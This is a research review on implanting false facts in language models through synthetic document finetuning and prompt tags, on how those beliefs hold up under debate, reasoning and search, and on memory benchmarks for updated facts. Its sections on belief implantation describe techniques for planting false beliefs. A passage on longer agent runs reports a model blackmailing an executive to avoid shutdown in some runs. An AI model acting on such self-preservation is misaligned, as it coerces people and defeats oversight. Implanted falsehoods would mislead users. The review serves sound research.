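In the printed debate about the Kansas vote, the opponent asks how such a narrow victory could change the law so quickly, and why a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would lead to a six-week ban. The SDF model's replies cite the rural turnout and the continuing court cases, and the last one still gives the result as 52 to 48 percent, after well over a thousand words of argument. But the opponent only attacks the coherence of the story, and the universe context had given the model a coherent story to defend. The opponent never says that voters rejected the amendment, whereas the user in FOE states the original answer outright.

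Another experiment presented the models with real facts that contradict the implanted one. The SDF models mostly reconciled the two, often with vague phrases about needing a "nuanced understanding". So their success doesn't depend entirely on having an opponent who argues only from within the invented story.

The prompted model's debate about Kansas ends with an apology, which describes the model's account as "problematic" and contradictory. The model loses confidence in the edit but doesn't revert to the original answer, since it never states that the amendment failed.

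The scoring has trouble with replies like this, because Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers. If $F$ conversations end with the false fact and $T$ with the true one, the reported rate is

$$\frac{F}{F+T}$$

Suppose 45 of 100 debates end with the false fact, 5 with the true one, and 50 with a reply that commits to neither. The rate would be 90 percent, even though fewer than half of the models still asserted the implanted fact. The judge is also instructed to count an answer as ambiguous if it contains substantial elements of both versions, so answers that contradict themselves, like the article about the iPod, would be excluded from the results. A count of the discarded answers for each method would be more informative than the rate alone.

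The debate also needs a comparison with genuine knowledge. In the tests by Basta and colleagues, the unedited Llama 3.3 70B gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. The falsehoods implanted in the same model held up better in debate, likely because Claude's arguments, which don't always supply another answer, put less pressure on the model than a user who keeps repeating one. SDF may also make a model less likely to change its answers in general. Having Claude argue against true facts in the unedited model would help separate these explanations.

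AlphaEdit's poor result is the weakest evidence in the comparison. Like ROME, the method ties an edit to the end of the subject's name, so it suits claims with a short subject and a short object. A claim such as "The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" needs its context, because "The amendment passed" doesn't identify the vote. But with that context included, the representation encodes the whole phrase and not just the subject. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewrites of each claim and saw no consistent improvement, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the result. Still, AlphaEdit often implanted only one part of the story, so we can learn little from the debate about how long its successful one-sentence edits last.

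### Where implausible facts give way

SDF works poorly for some egregiously false facts when the prompt invites doubt. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity uses it to solve physics problems, but correctly identifies the law as false when asked to criticize a text that states it. This failure doesn't require a long conversation. Neither SDF nor prompting does well on egregiously false facts when the model is shown the true and invented worlds side by side and asked which is more likely.

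When Slocum and colleagues added a system prompt that restated the false fact to models already trained with SDF, belief in egregious facts fell significantly, while belief in subtle facts and in events before the cutoff rose slightly. Perhaps the prompt draws attention to a claim the model would otherwise use without examining it.

Similarly, when the researchers opened every document with a warning that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false, the warning affected only the egregious facts. The more plausible facts took hold about as well as before. For these facts, the model seems to learn what a document claims largely regardless of whether the document is trustworthy.

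Some of these models might only be pretending to believe the false facts, so Slocum and colleagues compared them with an unedited model told to pretend that the false fact was true. The unedited model kept up the pretense well on direct questions but much less well when told to scrutinize its beliefs. It also gave the false answer less often in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, while SDF models in those scenarios still held on to subtle facts and events before the cutoff. Simple pretending is therefore an unlikely explanation for those two classes of facts.

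The debate evidence doesn't settle whether the models believe the facts in any stronger sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a blog post that replicates some earlier results on synthetic document finetuning (SDF), argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers could easily check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns after SDF, and that sensitivity to context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about and less on how the model acquired it. The gravity model fits that view, since its answer changes with the kind of question.

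Measurements inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, show a similar divide between plausible and implausible facts. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. On topics left out of their training, the classifiers recognized most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. These results don't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the classifiers caught. The synthetic documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the classifiers may partly rely on traces of that wording.

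### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice that a fact is wrong and tests whether the fact lasts through a longer output. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts, two from each class except events after the cutoff. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 thinking steps, asking for more rigorous analysis, asking it to think for between five seconds and a full working day, and forcing an exact number of tokens. The instructions always told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions.

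None of the four consistently weakened the implanted facts. In one example, the model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It reasons for nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledges that 350°F is common advice, and still chooses 450°F. By contrast, ROME edits in FOE often failed once the model had to discuss the evidence before answering. The two tests differ in model, type of fact and scoring, so the editing method is only one possible reason for the difference.

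The reasoning texts also show when a model settles on an answer, which the studies of edited articles did not record. Models changed sides during their reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. They usually changed from the false version to the true one on egregious facts, and from the true version to the false one on more plausible facts. So when the original answer returns, it usually returns near the start, and the model then sticks to it. These results don't suggest that an SDF fact gradually fades as the output grows.

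The test stops at 1,200 reasoning tokens, perhaps 900 words, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. That is longer than the texts in most of the earlier tests but short for a current reasoning model. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. A future model trained with that reward might question its beliefs.

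The SDF models also gave the implanted answer just as often when the researchers surrounded questions with up to ten unrelated clauses, a technique that can defeat shallow fine-tuning. This agrees with the tests of weight edits in which unrelated conversation had little effect, although ten clauses are much shorter than ten turns.

### One model for any fact in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger try to avoid this by training a model once to accept whatever a tag in its system prompt contains. They compute the loss on the training documents but not on the tags. Additional examples with an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag teach the model to answer normally when it is given no relevant fact.

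Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. An answer that starts with "the provided facts say" fails, because a person who knows a fact wouldn't normally attribute it to a note they had just read. On simple questions about facts that the model hadn't seen in training, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase in the number of facts after that added about 0.1.

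These figures may be slightly too high. The paper's appendix gives about 0.54 for the model trained on 100 facts, excluding answers that cite the prompt, which suggests the 0.65 includes some of those answers. Model size may also be a problem. After training on 1,000 or more facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of the facts, but at most 20 percent of its answers did so without citing the prompt. The larger model apparently treats the tag mostly as an instruction.

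Pressure from the user widens the gap to ordinary SDF. The user quotes the fact and asks whether it is accurate, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate SDF models on 10,000 documents each, and these resisted better. A second run of the same test, with four conversations on each of 80 facts, gives exact rates for the models that read the fact from the tag:

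| Model | Conversations in which the model still asserted the fact after both rebuttals (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.6 |
| Trained on tagged facts | 47 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 55 |

The reinforcement learning rewards answers that act on the tagged fact without naming their source. It raised the result under push-back, but it also trains directly on the paper's main measure of belief, which the authors warn makes that measure harder to trust.

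The table doesn't give a reversion rate, because a conversation counts as lost even if the model rejected the fact at the first question. If the trained model had accepted 80 percent of the facts at first, a final score of 47 percent would mean it kept about 59 percent of those. The untrained model's 0.6 percent is a weak baseline for prompting, because that model saw only the bare fact in a tag and not a persuasive system prompt.

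Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. For false facts in the tag, these words appeared often in the untrained model but almost never in the trained one. The trained model still failed to hold the fact in over half of the push-back conversations, and the word count didn't predict which facts would last.

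Separate SDF runs make models more willing to accept invented things as real, which may also lead them to defend an implanted invention more firmly under pressure. When asked whether invented minerals, rivers and companies were real, the unedited model gave "real" an average probability of 0.01, compared with 0.34 for the SDF models and 0.12 for the model with the tag. The SDF models still recognized most famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, as fictional.

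### Search results and longer agent runs

An agent that can search the web may find the original answer. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by giving the model a search result that described the true facts in detail. This greatly reduced belief in the implanted facts, far more than arguments or requests to think again did. The same evidence had less effect when it came from a user, and the least when it was in the system prompt.

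This weakness reflects Llama 3.3 70B's strong general tendency to accept search results, and isn't specific to SDF. When the search result described the false world instead, the unedited model accepted it about as readily for most kinds of fact, even though it contradicted what the model had already learned. The weakness still matters for anyone deploying an edited agent, because the agent may lose the implanted fact as soon as it looks it up.

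The agent tasks in the SDF study don't show whether a fact lasts through many steps. In one, the model gets a list of tools and must improve a trading algorithm. The SDF model builds the invented theory it was trained on, about traders and Fibonacci numbers, into the code, but it writes the whole plan in a single reply. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted the model's sentiment on directly related questions but not its behavior on downstream tasks. Those topics involve values as well as facts, which may explain why the training carried over less than in the SDF study.

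Sutradhar and Roger ran longer tests of up to 22 turns, in which the model works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and could use the executive's affair for blackmail. In one condition, the tag said that the mailbox was real and in live use. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the tagged fact and 13 of 120 without it, which is not a clear difference. They don't claim that the model believed the tagged fact, since the runs measured only whether its behavior changed. They could test persistence by asking about an unrelated implanted fact at the start, middle and end of each run.

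## Changed facts that must be found far back in a long context

An in-context edit works only while the model can find it and uses it over anything else in the text. IKE's edits mostly still worked after a few hundred words of dialogue, but models often abandoned facts in a prompt tag when a user objected to them. Assistants that keep long records have a different problem. If a user mentions a job in March and a new one in September, the record keeps both messages. To name the current employer, the model has to find the newer message among perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens and ignore the older one, which matches the question just as well.

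### A numbered list in which the later fact counts

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, test this with FactConsolidation, part of their benchmark MemoryAgentBench. The facts come from MQuAKE, a knowledge-editing dataset with questions that require chaining several facts. Each MQuAKE edit pairs a true fact with a false replacement. Hu and colleagues write both as numbered statements, put the replacement after the original, and combine many such pairs into one list. The four lists have 455, 2,310, 4,580 and 18,332 statements and are about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens long. The model gets the list in pieces, each with a request to memorize it. Hu and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that newer facts have larger numbers and that it should use the newest fact when facts conflict.

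Suppose a list contains these four statements among hundreds of others:

| Number | Statement |
|---|---|
| 12 | The author of *Misery* is Stephen King. |
| 58 | Richard Dawkins is a citizen of the United Kingdom. |
| 203 | The author of *Misery* is Richard Dawkins. |
| 341 | Richard Dawkins is a citizen of Norway. |

For the single-hop question "Who wrote *Misery*?", the right answer is Richard Dawkins. To answer the multi-hop question "Which country is the author of *Misery* a citizen of?", the model has to use statement 203 to get from the novel to Dawkins and statement 341 to get from Dawkins to Norway. Using the old fact at either step gives a wrong answer.

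Because the original statements are true, a model that gives the old answer, "Stephen King", may have copied it from statement 12, or it may have ignored the list and used what it learned in pretraining.

### Scores from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens

Hu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, later ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on all 800 questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers to single-hop questions, then to multi-hop questions:

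| Model | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 / 28 | 88 / 10 | 85 / 13 | 60 / 5 |
| o4-mini | 100 / 80 | 61 / 14 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | – | 78 / 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 83 | 96 / 61 | 95 / 56 | 77 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 90 | 98 / 70 | 98 / 71 | 65 / 9 |

Models can keep track of a changed fact over a long text when asked about it directly. Both Gemini models answered at least 95 percent of direct questions correctly at 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Scores fell earlier and much further on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Pro dropped from 90 percent on the shortest list to 9 percent on the longest. The exact figures for the longest list are somewhat uncertain, because each Gemini model ran only once and Pro did worse than Flash at that length. All of these models date from 2025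 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may do better.

Hu and colleagues took the drop in o4-mini's scores between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens as evidence that memory agents lack long-range reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 and 70 percent on the same 32,000-token list, so not all reasoning models fail at that length.

GPT-4o's multi-hop score is low even at 6,000 tokens, perhaps because the benchmark cuts answers off at 10 tokens, too few to write out the steps. GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and the benchmark drops the earliest pieces once the window is full, so the model received at most half of the longest list. It still answered 60 percent of the single-hop questions correctly, compared with 30 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose window could hold the whole list.

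Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than a model that kept as much of the list as it could in its context. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, keeping the list in context scored 45 percent on single-hop questions and 5 percent on multi-hop questions at 262,000 tokens. Keyword search (BM25) scored 48 and 3 percent, and HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves from a graph of facts, scored 54 and 5 percent. MemGPT, Mem0 and Zep, which were built to give agents a lasting memory, scored 28, 18 and 7 percent on single-hop questions and at most 3 percent on multi-hop questions.

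### What a fixed rule can answer

A short program without any language model beats all of these scores on the longest list. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote 35 sentence patterns that split each statement into a subject, a relation and an object. The program keeps only the latest object for each subject and relation, then answers a question by following up to six links from a name in it. The researchers developed it on the shortest list and froze it before running it on the others. It answered 80.25 percent of all questions correctly:

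| | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, single-hop (%) | 100 | 95 | 93 | 88 |
| Program, multi-hop (%) | 95 | 62 | 73 | 36 |
| Multi-hop questions with an answer the rule can't reach | 4 | 13 | 9 | 34 |

Hu and colleagues present FactConsolidation as a test of "selective forgetting", the ability to revise or discard outdated information. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that the test mostly requires bookkeeping. This isn't a serious objection when studying whether in-context edits persist, because the model has to keep track of the latest statement. Their audit matters more for interpreting the scores.

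A version of the program that keeps the earliest statement instead of the latest still answers 29 percent of the single-hop questions correctly, almost always because the list never changes the fact in question. A model that ignored every update could score around 29 percent too, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's 30 percent on the longest list is little evidence that it followed the updates.

Some of the answers in the key also break the benchmark's rule. One question asks for the capital of the country where the sport played by the footballer Rogério Ceni originated. According to the list, that country is India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi and statement 341 changes it to Grosseto, but the key still gives New Delhi. This is probably because each MQuAKE question comes with its own small set of edits, and when one list combines them all, an edit meant for one question can overwrite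 a fact that another question relies on. MQuAKE's documentation describes similar conflicts in one of the dataset's subsets.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 such questions, including 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions on the longest list, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would get only about 66 percent on those 100.

However, the faulty key explains few of the failures. On those 67 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the program's answer 17 times, the key's answer 7 times and something else 43 times. Replacing the key's answers with the program's would raise Pro's total by only 10 questions out of 800. Of the 36 multi-hop questions that the program solves on the longest list, Pro solved 4 and Flash 13, so most of the failures at 262,000 tokens are model errors, not errors in the key.

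A weaker model, at least, can still answer incorrectly when a search finds the right statements. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also combined keyword search with GPT-4o-mini. For 496 of the 800 questions, the search returned every statement the program had used, but the model answered only 53 percent of those questions correctly.

### Length or competing statements

A longer list puts more tokens between the edit and the question, and it also contains more statements that resemble the edit. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate the two. The argument starts from the share of attention that the relevant statement receives:

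$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_{j\neq *}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the attention score of the relevant statement, and each $s_j$ is the score of something else in the text. A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores add little to the denominator, while a few near-copies of the statement add a lot.

Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth in the text and, at the end of the text, asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of statements in the same form about 51 nouns. Long texts of the second kind also contained other codes for the river, about 50 at 32,768 tokens.

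The neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, still gave the right code in 96 to 99 percent of cases at 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across five small models and texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent when no other statement gave a code for the same noun, and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. The logarithm of $1/a^*$ explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent.

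Distance alone therefore reduces even a small model's accuracy very little on a simple lookup. The figures for rival statements are harder to use, because the task as Liu describes it gives the model no way to know which of the river's codes is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time with one rival and about 2 percent of the time with 50. Much of the loss that Liu attributes to competition is therefore unavoidable for any model. FactConsolidation, by contrast, numbers its statements, so each conflict has a solution.

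In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tested a case in which the newest statement is the correct one. An object in a simulated household moves one, two, four or eight times, and Qwen3-4B has to say where it is now. The model receives ten retrieved messages about this and other objects, always around 600 characters in total. With the messages sorted by similarity to the question, accuracy fell from 100 percent after one move to 25 percent after eight. When the model read the object's moves in chronological order, accuracy after eight moves was still 94 percent. Numbering the messages chronologically without reordering them raised accuracy only to 64 percent. Conflicting statements can therefore cause wrong answers even in a very short text, mainly because the model can't tell which one is newest.

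Rivals don't fully explain the FactConsolidation scores, though. Qin and Lu found that updates affect 55 to 63 percent of the facts on the lists they used, whether short or long, so a fact on the longest list probably doesn't have many more direct rivals than one on the shortest. But the longest list has forty times as many similar statements about other subjects. Liu found such statements nearly harmless in texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Either they become harmful when there are thousands of them, or the length of the text itself matters.

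*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) offers evidence that input length itself hurts performance. It tested five models on math, question answering and coding. Performance dropped by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. The drop was similar when all the evidence came right before the question. In the most direct test, the researchers hid the extra tokens from the model's attention but kept their positions, which removed any distracting text. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9 percent at 30,000 tokens. The paper proposes having the model recite the evidence before solving the problem, so that it can work from a short text.

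Liu replies that hiding tokens can itself reduce accuracy. On the river task, hiding neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same text had not lowered it when visible. The hidden tokens leave long gaps between positions, which did not occur in the model's training.

This reply works well for lookups but is incomplete for harder questions. On MMLU, hiding 30,000 tokens lowered two larger models' scores by 11 to 18 points, much as in the original study, but Liu tested visible neutral text only up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent with no added text, 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 53.9 percent with the text hidden. Visible blank space lowered its score to 36.0 percent, so some kinds of added length clearly reduce accuracy. Multi-hop questions require some reasoning as well as lookup, so length may partly explain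 why their scores fall so fast.

### Revising the store as text arrives

If old and new statements compete when the model answers, a system can try to settle the conflict earlier, when the new fact comes in. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, did this with a system called ERASE. It keeps a store of short facts, each with a record of when it was true, and revises the store whenever a document or a piece of conversation arrives:

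1. Retrieve the stored facts most similar to the new text.
2. Ask a language model whether the text supports, contradicts or doesn't affect each of them.
3. Rewrite each contradicted fact so that it is true again, or mark it as false from that date on.
4. Extract the new facts from the text and add them.

For example, after an article reports the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the stored fact about Scotland's head of state changes to name King Charles III. A system that only adds articles would keep both versions and might retrieve the old one.

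To test ERASE, Li and colleagues built the CLARK dataset. One part has 1,149 news articles about facts that changed between November 2021 and April 2024. The multiple-choice questions include every answer that is true at some point, so an outdated answer is always available. The other part has 100 invented conversations of about 11,000 tokens, in which the speakers' jobs, hobbies and relationships change.

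On the news and on conversations that state every change directly, ERASE beat standard retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 with Llama-3-8B. On the news it also beat Mixtral reading the articles directly, because the articles soon outgrew the model's 32,000-token window. The conversations fit in the window, and there the result was the opposite. In the published version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give these accuracies for Mixtral, in percent:

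| Method | Stated changes: fact never changed | Stated: changed once | Stated: changed twice or more | Implied changes: changed once | Implied: changed twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 86.0 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Retrieved facts, never revised | 82.7 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 18.0 | 30.2 |
| ERASE | 82.0 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 20.1 | 27.2 |
| Whole conversation in the context | 88.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 43.2 | 54.3 |

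Reading the whole conversation was better in every column, including for facts that had never changed. Splitting text into short facts loses some information before any of them are revised. With Llama-3-8B, much of the gain over standard retrieval came from storing separate facts, since revising them added only about 3 points.

The last two columns show results for multi-hop updates, where the text doesn't state some consequences of a change. If Bob says he has left Microsoft for Google, he may not mention that Jane is no longer his coworker. ERASE revises only the facts it retrieves, and it often failed to retrieve facts like those about Jane. Both language models also had trouble working out such consequences.

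A revised store takes fewer tokens overall than the whole conversation once people ask about eight questions for each piece of conversation added. Adding a piece took about 42,000 tokens of processing, but each question then took 1,700, compared with 7,300 for the whole conversation.

Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, also settles conflicts on arrival, but it keeps the replaced value and records what replaced it. They tested it on FactConsolidation with Qwen3-4B. The stale rate is the share of single-hop questions about replaced facts that the model answered with the old value. All figures are percentages, and where a cell has three, they are for 6,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens:

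| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Stale rate at 6,000 / 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, as much as fits | 32 / 31 / 0 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 79.7 / – |
| Mem0 | 36 / 45 / 30 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 43.8 / 59.2 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 69 / 47 / 39 | 11 / 3 / 6 | 35.9 / 22.5 |
| Twelve retrieved facts | 71 / 72 / 86 | 17 / 12 / 9 | 37.5 / 11.3 |
| The same, with order numbers | 94 / 94 / 90 | 14 / 10 / 8 | 6.3 / 5.6 |
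| P-Mem, one lookup | 95 / 95 / 88 | 41 / 21 / 11 | 4.7 / 4.2 |
| P-Mem, up to three lookups | 96 / 94 / 87 | 53 / 37 / 29 | 3.1 / 7.0 |

With the whole 6,000-token list in its context, this small model gave the original answer to four out of five questions about replaced facts. GPT-4o got 92 percent of the single-hop questions right on the same list, so an apparent failure of in-context edits can be a failure of small models. For single-hop questions, adding order numbers to the retrieved facts worked about as well as P-Mem. The search had usually found the new statement, and the model only needed an indication that it was newer.

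On multi-hop questions, numbered facts score low, which Qin and Lu attribute to errors that compound from step to step. That can't be the whole explanation, because if each lookup succeeded 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, four in a row would succeed 78 percent of the time, far above the 14 percent they measured. The search probably never finds the facts needed for the later steps, since a question about *Misery* shares no words with a statement about Dawkins's citizenship. This would also explain why extra lookups helped P-Mem so much on the longest list. P-Mem's lead with a single lookup may come from having no outdated versions among its twelve facts, which leaves room for other useful facts.

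*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) tests newer models. Its system, RD-Forget, stores everything but has a language model select the relevant facts for each question, leaving out replaced ones unless the question is about the past. With this system, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 74 percent on the multi-hop questions for the 6,000-token list, but only 51 percent when the replaced facts stayed in the selection. Old values can therefore mislead a 2026 model too. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90 percent of the same questions right by reading the entire list, so it isn't clear that a list this short needs a memory system.

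### Retiring the old fact, or the wrong one

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, distinguishes a memory store's ability to return a new fact from its ability to retire the old one, and argues that most memory benchmarks test only retrieval. A system can do well on those benchmarks and still suggest a password that the user changed three months ago. In Yang's benchmark, ForgetEval, a store passes a case only if its top ten results include everything they should and nothing the store should have dropped. On 385 deliberately difficult cases, three ordinary stores passed 63 to 68 percent. Two stores that called a language model whenever they had to replace or delete something passed 92 to 93 percent.

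The same addition changed no scores on FactConsolidation, where Yang's six systems all scored 100 percent on single-hop questions and between 17 and 37 percent on multi-hop ones. The perfect single-hop scores suggest that Yang counts a question as answered when the new fact appears in the retrieved text, even if the old one is there too. Scoring that way can't show whether a system has retired the old fact. Yang also says that a language model usually judges the benchmark's answers, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the official code only checks whether the correct answer appears in the output.

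A model must detect that a fact is out of date before it can stop using it, which is harder when the statements are not numbered. *STALE* (2026) tests cases where a later message only implies that an earlier one no longer holds. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 percent right overall, and most dedicated memory systems scored below 10 percent. A model can also detect a change and still fail to apply it. On one type of conflict, Qwen3.5-27B rejected the outdated fact 76 percent of the time when asked about it directly, but used the new fact in only 39 percent of the practical tasks that depended on it.

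Systems that delete outdated facts will therefore sometimes delete the wrong ones. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the effect of such errors with 530 synthetic questions whose facts carried labels such as "current" and "superseded". With correct labels, deleting the outdated facts raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points in three models. When Vinayaka replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Deleting a current fact was much worse than keeping an old one. With 40 percent of the relevant labels wrong, deletion still raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 10.7 points if the errors only caused old facts to be kept, but lowered it by 3.3 points if they caused current facts to be deleted.

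Keeping everything and only labeling it wasn't safe either. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the same wrong labels than with no labels, because the labels steered it toward the wrong fact.

The same thing happened on FactConsolidation. Vinayaka had GPT-4o-mini pick out the relevant statements from the 6,000-token list and group them by fact, then deleted all but the highest-numbered statement in each group. Single-hop accuracy rose from 36 to 80 percent, but multi-hop accuracy fell from 9 to 4 percent. The model often grouped statements about different facts. In the example about *Misery*, grouping statements 203 and 341 would delete the statement naming the novel's author and keep only the one giving Dawkins's citizenship. When the model first split each question into steps and grouped the statements for each step separately, deletion raised multi-hop accuracy from 14 to 28 percent.

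Vinayaka had adjusted the instructions after seeing failures on these questions, so the improvement may not carry over to others. On 100 new questions about the 32,000-token list, deletion raised accuracy only from 20 to 23 percent, which could be chance. The model picked out the statements it needed for only 26 percent of the new questions, which was the larger problem.

A store that keeps replaced values can undo a mistaken update. Qin and Lu gave their system, P-Mem, a wrong update and later a message that said the update was an error but did not repeat the earlier value. P-Mem restored the earlier value every time, while a version that deleted replaced values never did.
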